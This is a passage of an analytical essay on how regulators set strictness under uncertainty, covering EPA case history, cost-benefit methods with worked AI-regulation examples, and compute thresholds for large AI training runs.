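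Hazardous air pollutants are stronger evidence because the pattern lasted for two decades. From 1970 the Clean Air Act required EPA to set limits for any pollutant it listed as hazardous, with "an ample margin of safety". Many of these pollutants cause cancer and have no known safe dose, so officials feared that listing one could oblige them to shut down whole industries. By 1990 they had listed only eight and regulated seven. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit had tried to ease the problem by letting EPA consider cost when it chose the margin of safety, though not when it decided what level was safe. Congress eventually listed 189 pollutants itself and based the initial limits on available technology. EPA could therefore no longer avoid regulating these pollutants by not listing them, and the consequences of listing were less severe.

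An agency that can't avoid a statutory trigger may try to change it. After EPA regulated greenhouse gases from cars, it concluded that factories and other buildings that emitted enough of them would need permits. The statute set the threshold at 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, which is so low for carbon dioxide that millions of buildings would have needed operating permits. EPA raised the threshold to as much as 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not change numbers Congress had written into law. It also held that greenhouse gas emissions alone could not bring a building under these permit programs.

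Judges respond to strict standards as well. In the Benzene case, OSHA wanted to apply the strictest feasible limit to every carcinogen. Stevens raised the trigger for regulation by requiring proof that the risk was significant, partly because he feared that OSHA's policy would impose "enormous costs that might produce little, if any, discernible benefit". He would have had less reason to require that proof if the law had let OSHA choose a mild measure for a minor risk.

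EPA has repeatedly tightened its air quality standards even though the law bars it from considering cost when setting them. Congress requires it to review the standards every five years, and citizens can sue if it misses the deadline, so it is harder for the agency to keep delaying. Cost can still affect when EPA acts. In 2011 President Obama asked EPA to withdraw a draft ozone standard, citing the burden of regulation during an economic recovery, and the agency didn't tighten the standard until 2015.

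EPA also did not avoid using the stricter Toxic Substances Control Act of 2016. The old version made the agency consider cost when deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable", a term that Sachs counted more than 35 times in the text. The new version bars EPA from considering cost in that decision. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must regulate until the risk is no longer unreasonable. In 2022 the agency found that methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, posed such a risk, and in 2024 it phased out all but 13 uses. The strict rule depended on a valid finding, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans overturned both in September 2026, as Mondaq's *TSCA Upheaval* explains.

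The views of an agency's leaders can therefore outweigh its reason to avoid a trigger. Leaders who oppose regulation can weaken the standard or attack the finding behind it. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) reports that in September 2026 EPA repealed some of its limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, mainly on grounds of cost and feasibility, and proposed to withdraw the 2015 findings that support the rest. Setty's *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* (2026) reports that a coalition led by New York challenged the repeal on October 1. A later administration could write new limits using the existing findings, but it would first have to establish the danger again if EPA had withdrawn them.

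## How cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis set strictness under uncertainty

A statute can require an agency to consider cost without specifying how to turn costs and risks into a rule. Economists and safety regulators have several methods for this. On the same facts, these methods can lead to anything from a notification requirement to a ban, and most need a probability that nobody has when the danger is scientifically uncertain.

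### The methods as formulas

Suppose a government is choosing a rule for large AI training runs. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe in a given year without any rule, and L the loss in dollars if one happens. Each possible rule costs C a year and removes a share r of the risk, which leaves a probability of p × (1 − r). C covers everything society gives up, including developers' paperwork and the benefits of models that nobody trains because of the rule.

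In these terms, the cost-effective rule is the cheapest one that keeps the remaining risk at or below a target, q:

minimize C, subject to p × (1 − r) ≤ q

Cost-benefit analysis needs no target. The expected loss without a rule is p × L, so a rule that removes a share r of the risk is worth p × L × r a year. The regulator chooses the rule with the highest net benefit, or no rule if every net benefit is negative:

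maximize p × L × r − C

A gross disproportion test favors safety by a set factor, k, which is greater than 1. The regulator adopts a measure unless its cost is more than k times its benefit:

adopt the measure unless C > k × p × L × r

English law on workplace safety uses a test like this. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The judges did not put a number on k. A regulator choosing among several rules can apply the test to each step up in strictness, comparing the extra cost with the extra safety.

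The target in the first formula has to come from somewhere else, such as a legislature or a treaty. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, for example, governments negotiated limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* cites estimates that the treaty would bring gains of $108 billion and would cost $59 billion if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, or $884 billion if they couldn't trade at all. Cost-effectiveness analysis identifies worldwide trading as the cheapest way to meet the limits, but it can't show whether the limits are too strict or too lenient. Cost-benefit analysis can, because it compares the gains with the costs. The treaty would pass at $59 billion and fail at $884 billion, and Sunstein reports that on the standard view it fails.

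### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The government can require developers to notify it of large training runs, to test models and add safeguards, or to get its approval before a run, or it can ban such runs. Even a ban leaves some risk, because somebody might break it or train a model abroad. The table gives invented yearly figures for each rule and its net benefit at three values of p.

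| Rule | Cost | Share of risk removed | Net benefit at p = 0.00001 | Net benefit at p = 0.0005 | Net benefit at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $1 million | 1% | $9 million | $499 million | $10 billion |
| Testing and safeguards | $50 million | 20% | $150 million | $9.95 billion | $200 billion |
| Prior approval | $2 billion | 40% | −$1.6 billion | $18 billion | $398 billion |
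| Ban | $50 billion | 95% | −$49 billion | −$2.5 billion | $900 billion |

When p is 0.00001, or one in 100,000, the expected loss without a rule is $1 billion a year. Testing has the highest net benefit because it removes a fifth of that loss, or $200 million, and costs $50 million. The ban would remove $950 million of expected loss but cost $50 billion. When p is 0.01, the expected loss is $1 trillion a year, and the ban is easily the best choice.

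Either probability could meet the trigger for precaution, since a loss of $100 trillion is plainly serious and Trouwborst's test requires no particular probability. Yet the best rule costs a thousand times as much in one case as in the other. Someone who knew only that the trigger had been met could not work out which rule to recommend, which strongly supports the trigger-only reading. The stringency reading gets some support too, since a greater danger leads to a stricter rule, but here the strictness comes from the cost-benefit formula and would be the same without a precautionary duty.

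Cost-effectiveness analysis can give almost any answer in this example, depending on the target. Suppose p is 0.00001. If the legislature accepts a remaining risk of one in 125,000 a year, testing just meets the target and is the cheapest rule that does. If it accepts only one in a million, only the ban meets the target. The ban would then be cost-effective, even though it would cost $50 billion to avoid an expected loss of $950 million.

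People also use "cost-effective" to mean the most safety per dollar, which is a poor guide to strictness. Each percentage point of the risk removed costs $1 million with notification, $2.5 million with testing, $50 million with prior approval and over $500 million with the ban. Notification therefore always ranks first on this measure, even if the catastrophe is nearly certain.

Under a gross disproportion test, the choice depends on k. At p = 0.00001, moving from testing to prior approval adds $1.95 billion in costs and $200 million in benefits, a ratio of 9.75. A regulator with k at 3 would stop at testing, while one with k at 10 would have to require prior approval, though only narrowly. Neither would impose the ban, because that further step costs 87 times its benefit.

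### Where the best rule changes

The stricter of two rules has the higher net benefit when its extra benefit exceeds its extra cost. If the rules cost C₁ and C₂ and remove shares r₁ and r₂ of the risk, the stricter one is better when

p > (C₂ − C₁) / (L × (r₂ − r₁))

Moving from testing to prior approval costs an extra $1.95 billion, and the extra share is 20 percent. Dividing $1.95 billion by 20 percent of $100 trillion gives a switching point of 0.0000975. Moving from prior approval to the ban costs an extra $48 billion, and the extra share is 55 percent, so the switching point is about 0.0009. No rule is worth its cost below a yearly probability of about one in a million. Notification alone is best from there to about 2.6 in a million, testing to about one in 10,000, prior approval to about one in 1,100, and the ban above that. Applying a gross disproportion test to each step divides every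 switching point by k.

These switch points depend as much on L and C as on the rules themselves. If the ban cost $1 trillion a year in lost medicines and inventions, the switch to a ban would come at a probability of about 0.018, and prior approval would be the best rule at p = 0.01. People who disagree about whether to ban large training runs may therefore be disagreeing about how much good the models would do.

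L is even harder to settle if the catastrophe is human extinction. American regulators value lives by what people accept in return for small risks. Sunstein explains that if workers typically demand $60 to face a one-in-100,000 chance of death, regulators value a statistical life at $6 million. At that rate, 8 billion lives come to $48 quadrillion. But Sunstein notes that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, in his study of catastrophic risks, used only $50,000 per life, which gives a total of $400 trillion, on the assumption that people would pay very little to avoid tiny risks. If p is 0.00001 and the rest of the example stays the same, testing is the best rule at $50,000 per life and the ban is best at $6 million. Neither total includes people who would have been born later, and Sunstein considers the right approach to future generations unsettled.

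### Using several estimates of the probability

The legal scholar Daniel Farber points out that cost-benefit analysis runs into difficulty when analysts can't quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. Runaway AI is one of his examples, because nothing like it has happened before. He warns that leaving such catastrophes out of the analysis could seriously distort it.

Officials can use cost-benefit analysis despite disagreement about p if they are willing to give each estimate a weight. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that p is 0.00001 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.01. The formula uses only the average, which is about 0.001. At that probability, the ban has a net benefit of $46 billion, against $38 billion for prior approval. The ban is therefore the better choice, even though officials think it will most likely turn out to be a mistake costing $49 billion a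 year.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify very strict regulation of a danger that most experts consider remote. But officials would choose the same ban if they had measured the probability precisely at 0.001. Uncertainty about p matters only when it raises the average, as it does here because one estimate is a thousand times the other. This is consistent with Stewart's view that uncertainty alone doesn't justify precaution.

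Choosing the probability weights is the harder problem. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that people sometimes have no basis for assigning any probability, a condition economists name after Frank Knight. He asks how anyone could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent for the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. He rejects as arbitrary the traditional approach of treating every possibility as equally likely, since officials who have no reason to favor one estimate also have no reason to think the estimates equally likely.

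Officials may still know that the probability lies within some range. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and recommends break-even analysis, which means checking whether a rule is worth its cost throughout the range. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even if it doesn't know where in that range the benefits fall.

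In the worked example, a range from 0.001 to 0.1 would justify the ban, because the ban is the best rule at every point in that range. A range from 0.00001 to 0.01 would rule out only notification, which is worse than testing at every point, and would leave testing, prior approval and the ban as options. Break-even analysis is more helpful to officials deciding whether to adopt one particular rule than to officials choosing how strict to be.

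Officials might also dislike not knowing the odds. Many people would rather bet on drawing a blue ball from an urn with equal numbers of blue and green balls than from one with an unknown mixture. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and Gollier and Treich list it in *Precautionary principle* among the effects that may support precaution. An ambiguity-averse official would give pessimistic estimates of p more weight than the evidence justified, and so would choose a stricter rule. This would make sense of Justice Preston's remark that more uncertain threats call for more precaution. It is less clear that a government should adopt this attitude, because the stricter rule has real costs and ambiguity aversion may reflect only discomfort with unknown odds.

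### Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle

Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids every option, but he still supports precaution against catastrophes. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He thinks regulators facing such risks might do best to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

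The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either win $100 or get shot. In the other, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea of the odds, you would be wise to choose the second gamble. Gardiner borrows three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

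Sunstein objects that these conditions make maximin nearly trivial, because almost anyone would remove a threat of catastrophe if doing so cost next to nothing. Serious precautions usually mean giving up something people care about. He therefore drops the condition about gains, which leaves him to decide how much a precaution may cost. In his example, it would clearly be acceptable for every nation to pay $2 million to end the catastrophic dangers of climate change. But if ending them required halving living standards worldwide, he would want evidence that the probability of catastrophe was not very low. He thinks less expensive steps combined with more research would be more sensible.

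Sunstein sets four limits on the principle. Regulators should not create new catastrophic risks in trying to prevent one. They should choose the least costly way to achieve their goals and avoid imposing extreme burdens on the people least able to bear them. They should also consider cost when deciding how strictly to regulate.

The requirement that means be cost-effective leaves the choice of aim open, as it does in Rio Principle 15. Sunstein's limit on expense constrains the aim, but only roughly, since he says that the costs should not be "huge". The invented ban costs $50 billion a year, which is over a hundred times the total that the world's nations would pay at $2 million each, and roughly a thousandth of what they would lose if living standards halved. The principle does not show whether that cost is huge.

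Still, the principle partly supports the stringency reading, because uncertainty itself can be a reason for strictness. Sunstein, a leading critic of strong precaution, says that a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities.

### Why maximin cannot rank rules that leave some risk

Maximin works best when one option eliminates the worst outcome, but in the worked example a catastrophe remains possible under every rule, even the ban. The worst outcome is therefore always a loss of $100 trillion plus the cost of the rule. Taken literally, maximin then recommends having no rule, because a catastrophe is slightly worse for a society that has also spent $50 billion on a ban. If officials leave out the cost of the rules, all the options tie. Either way, it makes no difference that the ban removes 95 percent of the risk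 and notification only 1 percent, because maximin does not use probabilities.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover without help or die anyway, and the chemical would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. The worst outcome is a dead lake and harmed animals, which can happen only if somebody adds the chemical. Maximin therefore recommends doing nothing. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice, but many people who want precaution would want to try to save the lake.

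Minimax regret is another method that needs no probabilities. For each option, the regulator finds the most its outcome could fall short of the best outcome available in the same circumstances, then chooses the option with the smallest such shortfall. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Doing nothing when the chemical would have saved the lake loses 7 points, while adding it needlessly loses 5, so a regulator using minimax regret would add it.

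The same method recommends the ban on training runs, however unlikely the catastrophe. The government's largest possible regret from the ban is the $50 billion it cost if no catastrophe was coming. Its largest possible regret from any milder rule is almost $100 trillion, if a catastrophe happened that only a ban would have prevented. These figures are the same even if the probability of catastrophe is one in a trillion. A regulator who doesn't use probabilities can therefore end up with no rule or with a ban, depending on which method she picks, and neither method is likely to recommend an intermediate rule.

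Sunstein's 2024 article is more doubtful about maximin than his earlier work. He imagines a new technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, regulators would ban it, which seems foolish if society can easily absorb the loss. He writes that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He suggests that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by eliminating it. This amounts to a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. He also thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities and can usually give at least a range.

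Sunstein's approach works well when one side of the comparison is small. It can justify a cheap precaution against extinction, or reject an expensive one against a minor loss. It helps much less when both sides are enormous, as they would be if advanced AI might either cure most diseases or kill everyone. Sunstein calls the end of his article a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

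### Weitzman's fat tails and Nordhaus's reply

The worked example sets the loss at $100 trillion and leaves out anything worse. The economist Martin Weitzman doubted that anyone can safely set such a limit. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can dominate the analysis, even when those outcomes are very unlikely.

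His argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, which contains the extreme outcomes. A tail is fat if probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance of losing $1 billion, which adds $10 million to the expected loss. With a thin tail, a loss ten times as large might be a hundredth as likely. The $10 billion loss then adds only $1 million, and larger losses soon add almost nothing. With a fat tail, a loss ten times as large might be a fifth as likely. Successive losses then add $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and so on, and the expected loss grows without limit.

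Weitzman traced fat tails to ignorance about the basic structure of a system, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Scientists use limited data to estimate both the response and how widely it could vary. Allowing for mistakes in both estimates makes extreme outcomes more probable. Weitzman found that the tail stays fat even when scientists update their beliefs correctly on new evidence, because they have too little experience of extreme conditions to rule them out.

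The result also depends on how people value losses. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Weitzman used a common version of this assumption in which the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. Combined with a fat tail, this assumption makes the expected loss from a catastrophe infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

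The theorem is a good reason not to drop extreme outcomes from an analysis just because they are unlikely. But a regulator can't use it to decide how strict to be. If the expected loss is infinite, a notification rule that removes 1 percent of it has an infinite benefit, and so does a ban that removes 95 percent. Both benefits stay infinite after subtracting a cost of $1 million or $50 billion. An analyst can make the figures finite by capping the worst possible loss, but the cap may then determine the answer, just as the value placed on a life did in the extinction example.

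In reply to the theorem, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) accepts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't cope with an unlimited expected loss, but argues that such a loss arises only under limited conditions concerning the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. If the probability of larger losses falls quickly enough, or if there is a limit to how bad even total ruin can be, the expected loss is finite and regulators can compare rules in the usual way. In an earlier critique, he warned that people who accepted the theorem could be overwhelmed by anxiety about an endless series of infinitely bad outcomes. A government willing to spend any amount to prevent each one would not have enough money to prevent them all.

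Nordhaus's reply is convincing against treating the loss as infinite. It is less helpful to a regulator who has to choose a finite figure, because caps of $100 trillion and $48 quadrillion can lead to very different rules. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. On that more modest view, the analysis is extremely sensitive to assumptions about the worst outcomes, which data can't settle. This applies to AI at least as much as to climate change, since climate scientists can study past warming, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to study.

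### When to act before learning more

A government can change a rule as it learns more. If research will reduce the uncertainty within a few years, the government could regulate lightly now and tighten the rule if the risk turns out to be high, or regulate strictly now and relax the rule if the risk turns out to be low.

The risk of irreversible harm favors being strict first. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) compares this to buying an option, which means paying to keep a choice open. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing an AI model now would bring $1 billion in benefits this year and $10 billion later, with a 1 percent chance of an irreversible loss of $900 billion. The expected loss is $9 billion, so release passes a cost-benefit test with an expected net benefit of $2 billion. Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous.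 Waiting gives up this year's $1 billion but leaves a 99 percent chance that the government can safely allow the release and secure the later $10 billion. The expected value of waiting is $9.9 billion, nearly five times that of releasing the model now.

The example quantifies Stewart's point about the value of learning more before an activity goes ahead. The option argument also goes further than the Rio wording, because it makes uncertainty a reason for a strict temporary rule if somebody is about to reduce that uncertainty.

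Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether this holds more generally. They imagined a society that consumes a good in two periods. The good may turn out to be toxic, and the damage, which comes in the second period, depends on how much people have consumed in total. Let c₁ and c₂ be consumption in the two periods, d the share of the first period's consumption that remains toxic, and x the unknown damage per unit. Society enjoys u(c₁) in the first period and the following in the second:

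v(c₂ − x × (d × c₁ + c₂))

Society receives scientific evidence about x before it chooses its second-period consumption, c₂. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that face the same initial risk, one of which expects better evidence than the other. If that society consumes less in the first period because it expects better evidence, then scientific uncertainty that will later shrink justifies stricter action now.

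The prospect of better evidence has two opposite effects on how much society consumes now. Society will be able to consume freely if the good is safe and cut back if it isn't, so it can expect to be better off later, which makes it worry less and consume more now. But beliefs will also change more once the evidence arrives, which makes future consumption harder to predict. A cautious society prepares for this by consuming less now.

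Which effect wins depends on two properties of v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much they save when their future becomes less certain. The marks stand for the first, second and third derivatives of v, so v′ is the value of a little more consumption. Gollier and colleagues proved that better evidence leads to less consumption now only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

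P ≥ 2A

This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Economists often assume that relative risk aversion, γ, which measures people's aversion to risking a given share of their wealth, stays the same as they get richer. For someone with wealth w, A is then γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so P is at least 2A only if γ is no greater than 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and some explanations of stock market returns need a value of about 30. If γ is above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect good now. If γ is 1, that prospect makes no difference, and Gollier and colleagues suggest this may help explain why learning hardly mattered in several well-known climate models that used that value.

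Even when the condition holds, it guarantees stricter action only in some cases, including small risks, risks with only two possible levels of damage, and a family of utility functions that covers the constant-γ case. In other cases, Gollier and colleagues found that action could become stricter or weaker, depending on the risk. A government's attitude to risk therefore isn't enough to justify precaution.

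They also added irreversibility by assuming that society can't remove the toxic substance faster than it naturally decays. In their numerical example with γ at 0.5, better evidence cut first-period consumption from 10 units to 4, or to less than 2 with irreversibility. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, and better evidence sometimes raised consumption and sometimes lowered it. Regulation can be irreversible too. They cite the economist Charles Kolstad's work on pollution controls that a country can't undo once it has paid for them, which is a reason to wait before paying.

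The model fits carbon dioxide better than AI. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so consuming less now directly reduces later damage. An AI catastrophe might come from a single training run, even if developers had used little computation before it. The result about prudence may therefore not apply to AI, but the option argument does, because extinction, unlike a temporary restriction, is irreversible.

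## How a compute threshold works as a trigger

Regulators can delay a dangerous training run only if they can identify it before there is a finished model to test. A compute threshold lets them do this using the number of operations that training will take, which developers can estimate in advance. The developer decides which operations count and compares the estimated total with the threshold. If the total is higher, the law's duties apply.

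### Estimating a training run

For a standard language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, developers estimate training compute as

6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion parameters and will train it on 20 trillion tokens:

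6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the 10^25 threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It falls below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, so the run would trigger the European duties but not those in SB 53.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The company's run would take 30,000 of these chips between ten and eleven weeks at that speed, and longer in practice, because chips rarely reach it. The European Commission's guidance covers both methods, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

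Large training runs cost so much that companies plan them carefully, so they usually have a good estimate of the compute before training begins. The law still has to specify when an estimate is firm enough to act on. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the run. They also want a clearer definition of "reasonable certainty" that a model will cross the threshold.

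### Deciding which operations count

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, for example to follow instructions. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the computation, and developers repeat it so often that measuring every version would be a burden. The AI Act and SB 53 nevertheless count fine-tuning as well as pre-training.

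The first of these reasons is weaker now. In late 2024 developers began using much heavier post-training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cites an estimate that developers could increase the computation used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Epoch AI didn't expect that pace to last much more than a year, but even a few months of it would make post-training too large to ignore.

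Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends on a project, including spending on abandoned versions and on any other model that helped train the final one. One model can help train another through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned.

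Suppose the company in the example first trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the rule counts that training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds a threshold of 10^26; otherwise, the total stays well below it. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used for both the original model and the distillation, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

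Casper and colleagues make two main exceptions. Developers would not have to count models and data that others have released openly, because anybody can already use them. They could also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, since otherwise a company could stay under the threshold by cutting its safety testing. An itemized report would let an auditor check whether each exception applies.

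Without such reports, outsiders have to guess how much compute a model used. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but a forum comment under *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies between 3 and 6 × 10^26. The public therefore can't tell whether GPT-4.5 crossed California's threshold.

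### A filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, but should usually rely on other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likewise treat a threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent.

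The case for using compute as a trigger is largely practical. Compute is cheap to measure, and companies that rent out computing power can help verify how much a developer used without seeing the model's design. A developer using a given training method can't easily cut compute without making the model worse. High thresholds also spare universities and small firms, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach them.

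The argument against using compute as more than a trigger is that it is only indirectly and loosely related to risk. More computation usually reduces a model's prediction errors, measured as its loss. Lower loss usually means greater capabilities, which usually mean greater risk. But capabilities sometimes jump or even decline as models grow. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. For example, the same hacking tool is less dangerous to a bank with good security.

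Heim and Koessler therefore suggest two stages. Developers above the threshold would notify the government and test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, whether or not anyone has shown that the platforms cause harm.

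They do allow compute alone to trigger a few safeguards. A company might have to protect a large model against theft during training, because waiting to test it afterwards would be too late. It could drop the protection if later tests showed the model was safe.

This arrangement fits the trigger-only reading well. Crossing the threshold shows that a model belongs to a group in which serious danger is plausible, and someone then has to find out more before deciding how strict to be. Crossing it is also weaker evidence than courts have usually required. In *Pfizer*, the Council could cite research on a particular antibiotic, whereas nobody can tell what a particular model can do from a compute figure of 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

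Some critics reject compute even as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, thinks the EU's threshold departs from technological neutrality, the idea that a law should apply equally whatever technique a product uses. How serious these objections are depends on how often the filter gives the wrong result.

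### Capable models below the threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of capability with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

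Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimates are 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb, which give a factor of about 6.

At that rate, another developer could match the company's 6 × 10^25 FLOP model a year later with 10^25 FLOP, right at the EU threshold. After two years it would need less than 2 × 10^24. But the estimate is very uncertain because the value of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and depending on the family, the yearly factor could be from 1 to 50. If it is 1, the compute needed doesn't fall and the threshold doesn't become outdated, but if it is 50, developers could match the company's model within six months while staying under the EU threshold.

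The next table lists capability scores from Ho and colleagues alongside Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. A model scores 0 if it gets half the questions right on WinoGrande, an older benchmark, and the best models' scores have risen by about 0.55 a year.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.09 |
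| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (speculative) | 2.26 |
| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 FLOP | 2.29 |
| o4-mini | Probably below 10^25 FLOP | 2.47 |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic may have used more than 15 times as much computation to train Opus. A regulator using the 10^25 threshold alone would have examined GPT-4 and missed a much more capable model.

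The comparison is limited because its benchmarks favor mathematics and reasoning, which small reasoning models do best, and because Epoch AI infers only from o4-mini's small size that it falls below the threshold. If OpenAI trained it with help from a larger model, a rule that counted the larger model's training compute too might have covered it. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the most capable models are always the ones with the most training compute.

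GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a similar case. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, though Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so it didn't treat GPT-5 as proof that compute had stopped mattering.

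In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought better post-training was unlikely to let a model match models that used orders of magnitude more compute. They suggested that cautious regulators set the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, to allow for future methods. That margin would have covered the tenfold saving Epoch AI describes, but left no room for further improvements.

A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computation on each answer (inference compute). *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing rule with a compute threshold attaches a duty to inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, though many current techniques stop helping after a certain point. It suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP,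 for models that developers have post-trained to benefit from long reasoning.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes converting unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. Using a thousand times the normal inference compute would count as roughly a hundred times more training compute, so a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be treated as if it had been trained with 2 × 10^26. Developers may not often use extra inference to stay under a training threshold, because it makes every answer more expensive.

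The conversion would be difficult to apply. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference than with training, and that the gains vary by task and by model. Users may also choose, often months after training, how long a model works on a problem. A regulator who waited to find out would lose the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that it applies in advance.

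### Harmless models above the threshold

In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. The list includes GPT-4 and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. The video generators can produce convincing fakes but are unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 Transformer article that defends thresholds, says that GPT-4 couldn't design such a weapon either.

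A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects this from trends in how much developers spend on their largest training runs, how many models they publish and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest. The first model it estimated above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. If those trends continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in the conservative scenario, where spending levels off, and 528 in the aggressive one. These projections count only notable models that involve a new training run, so a law that also covered modified versions could apply to many more.

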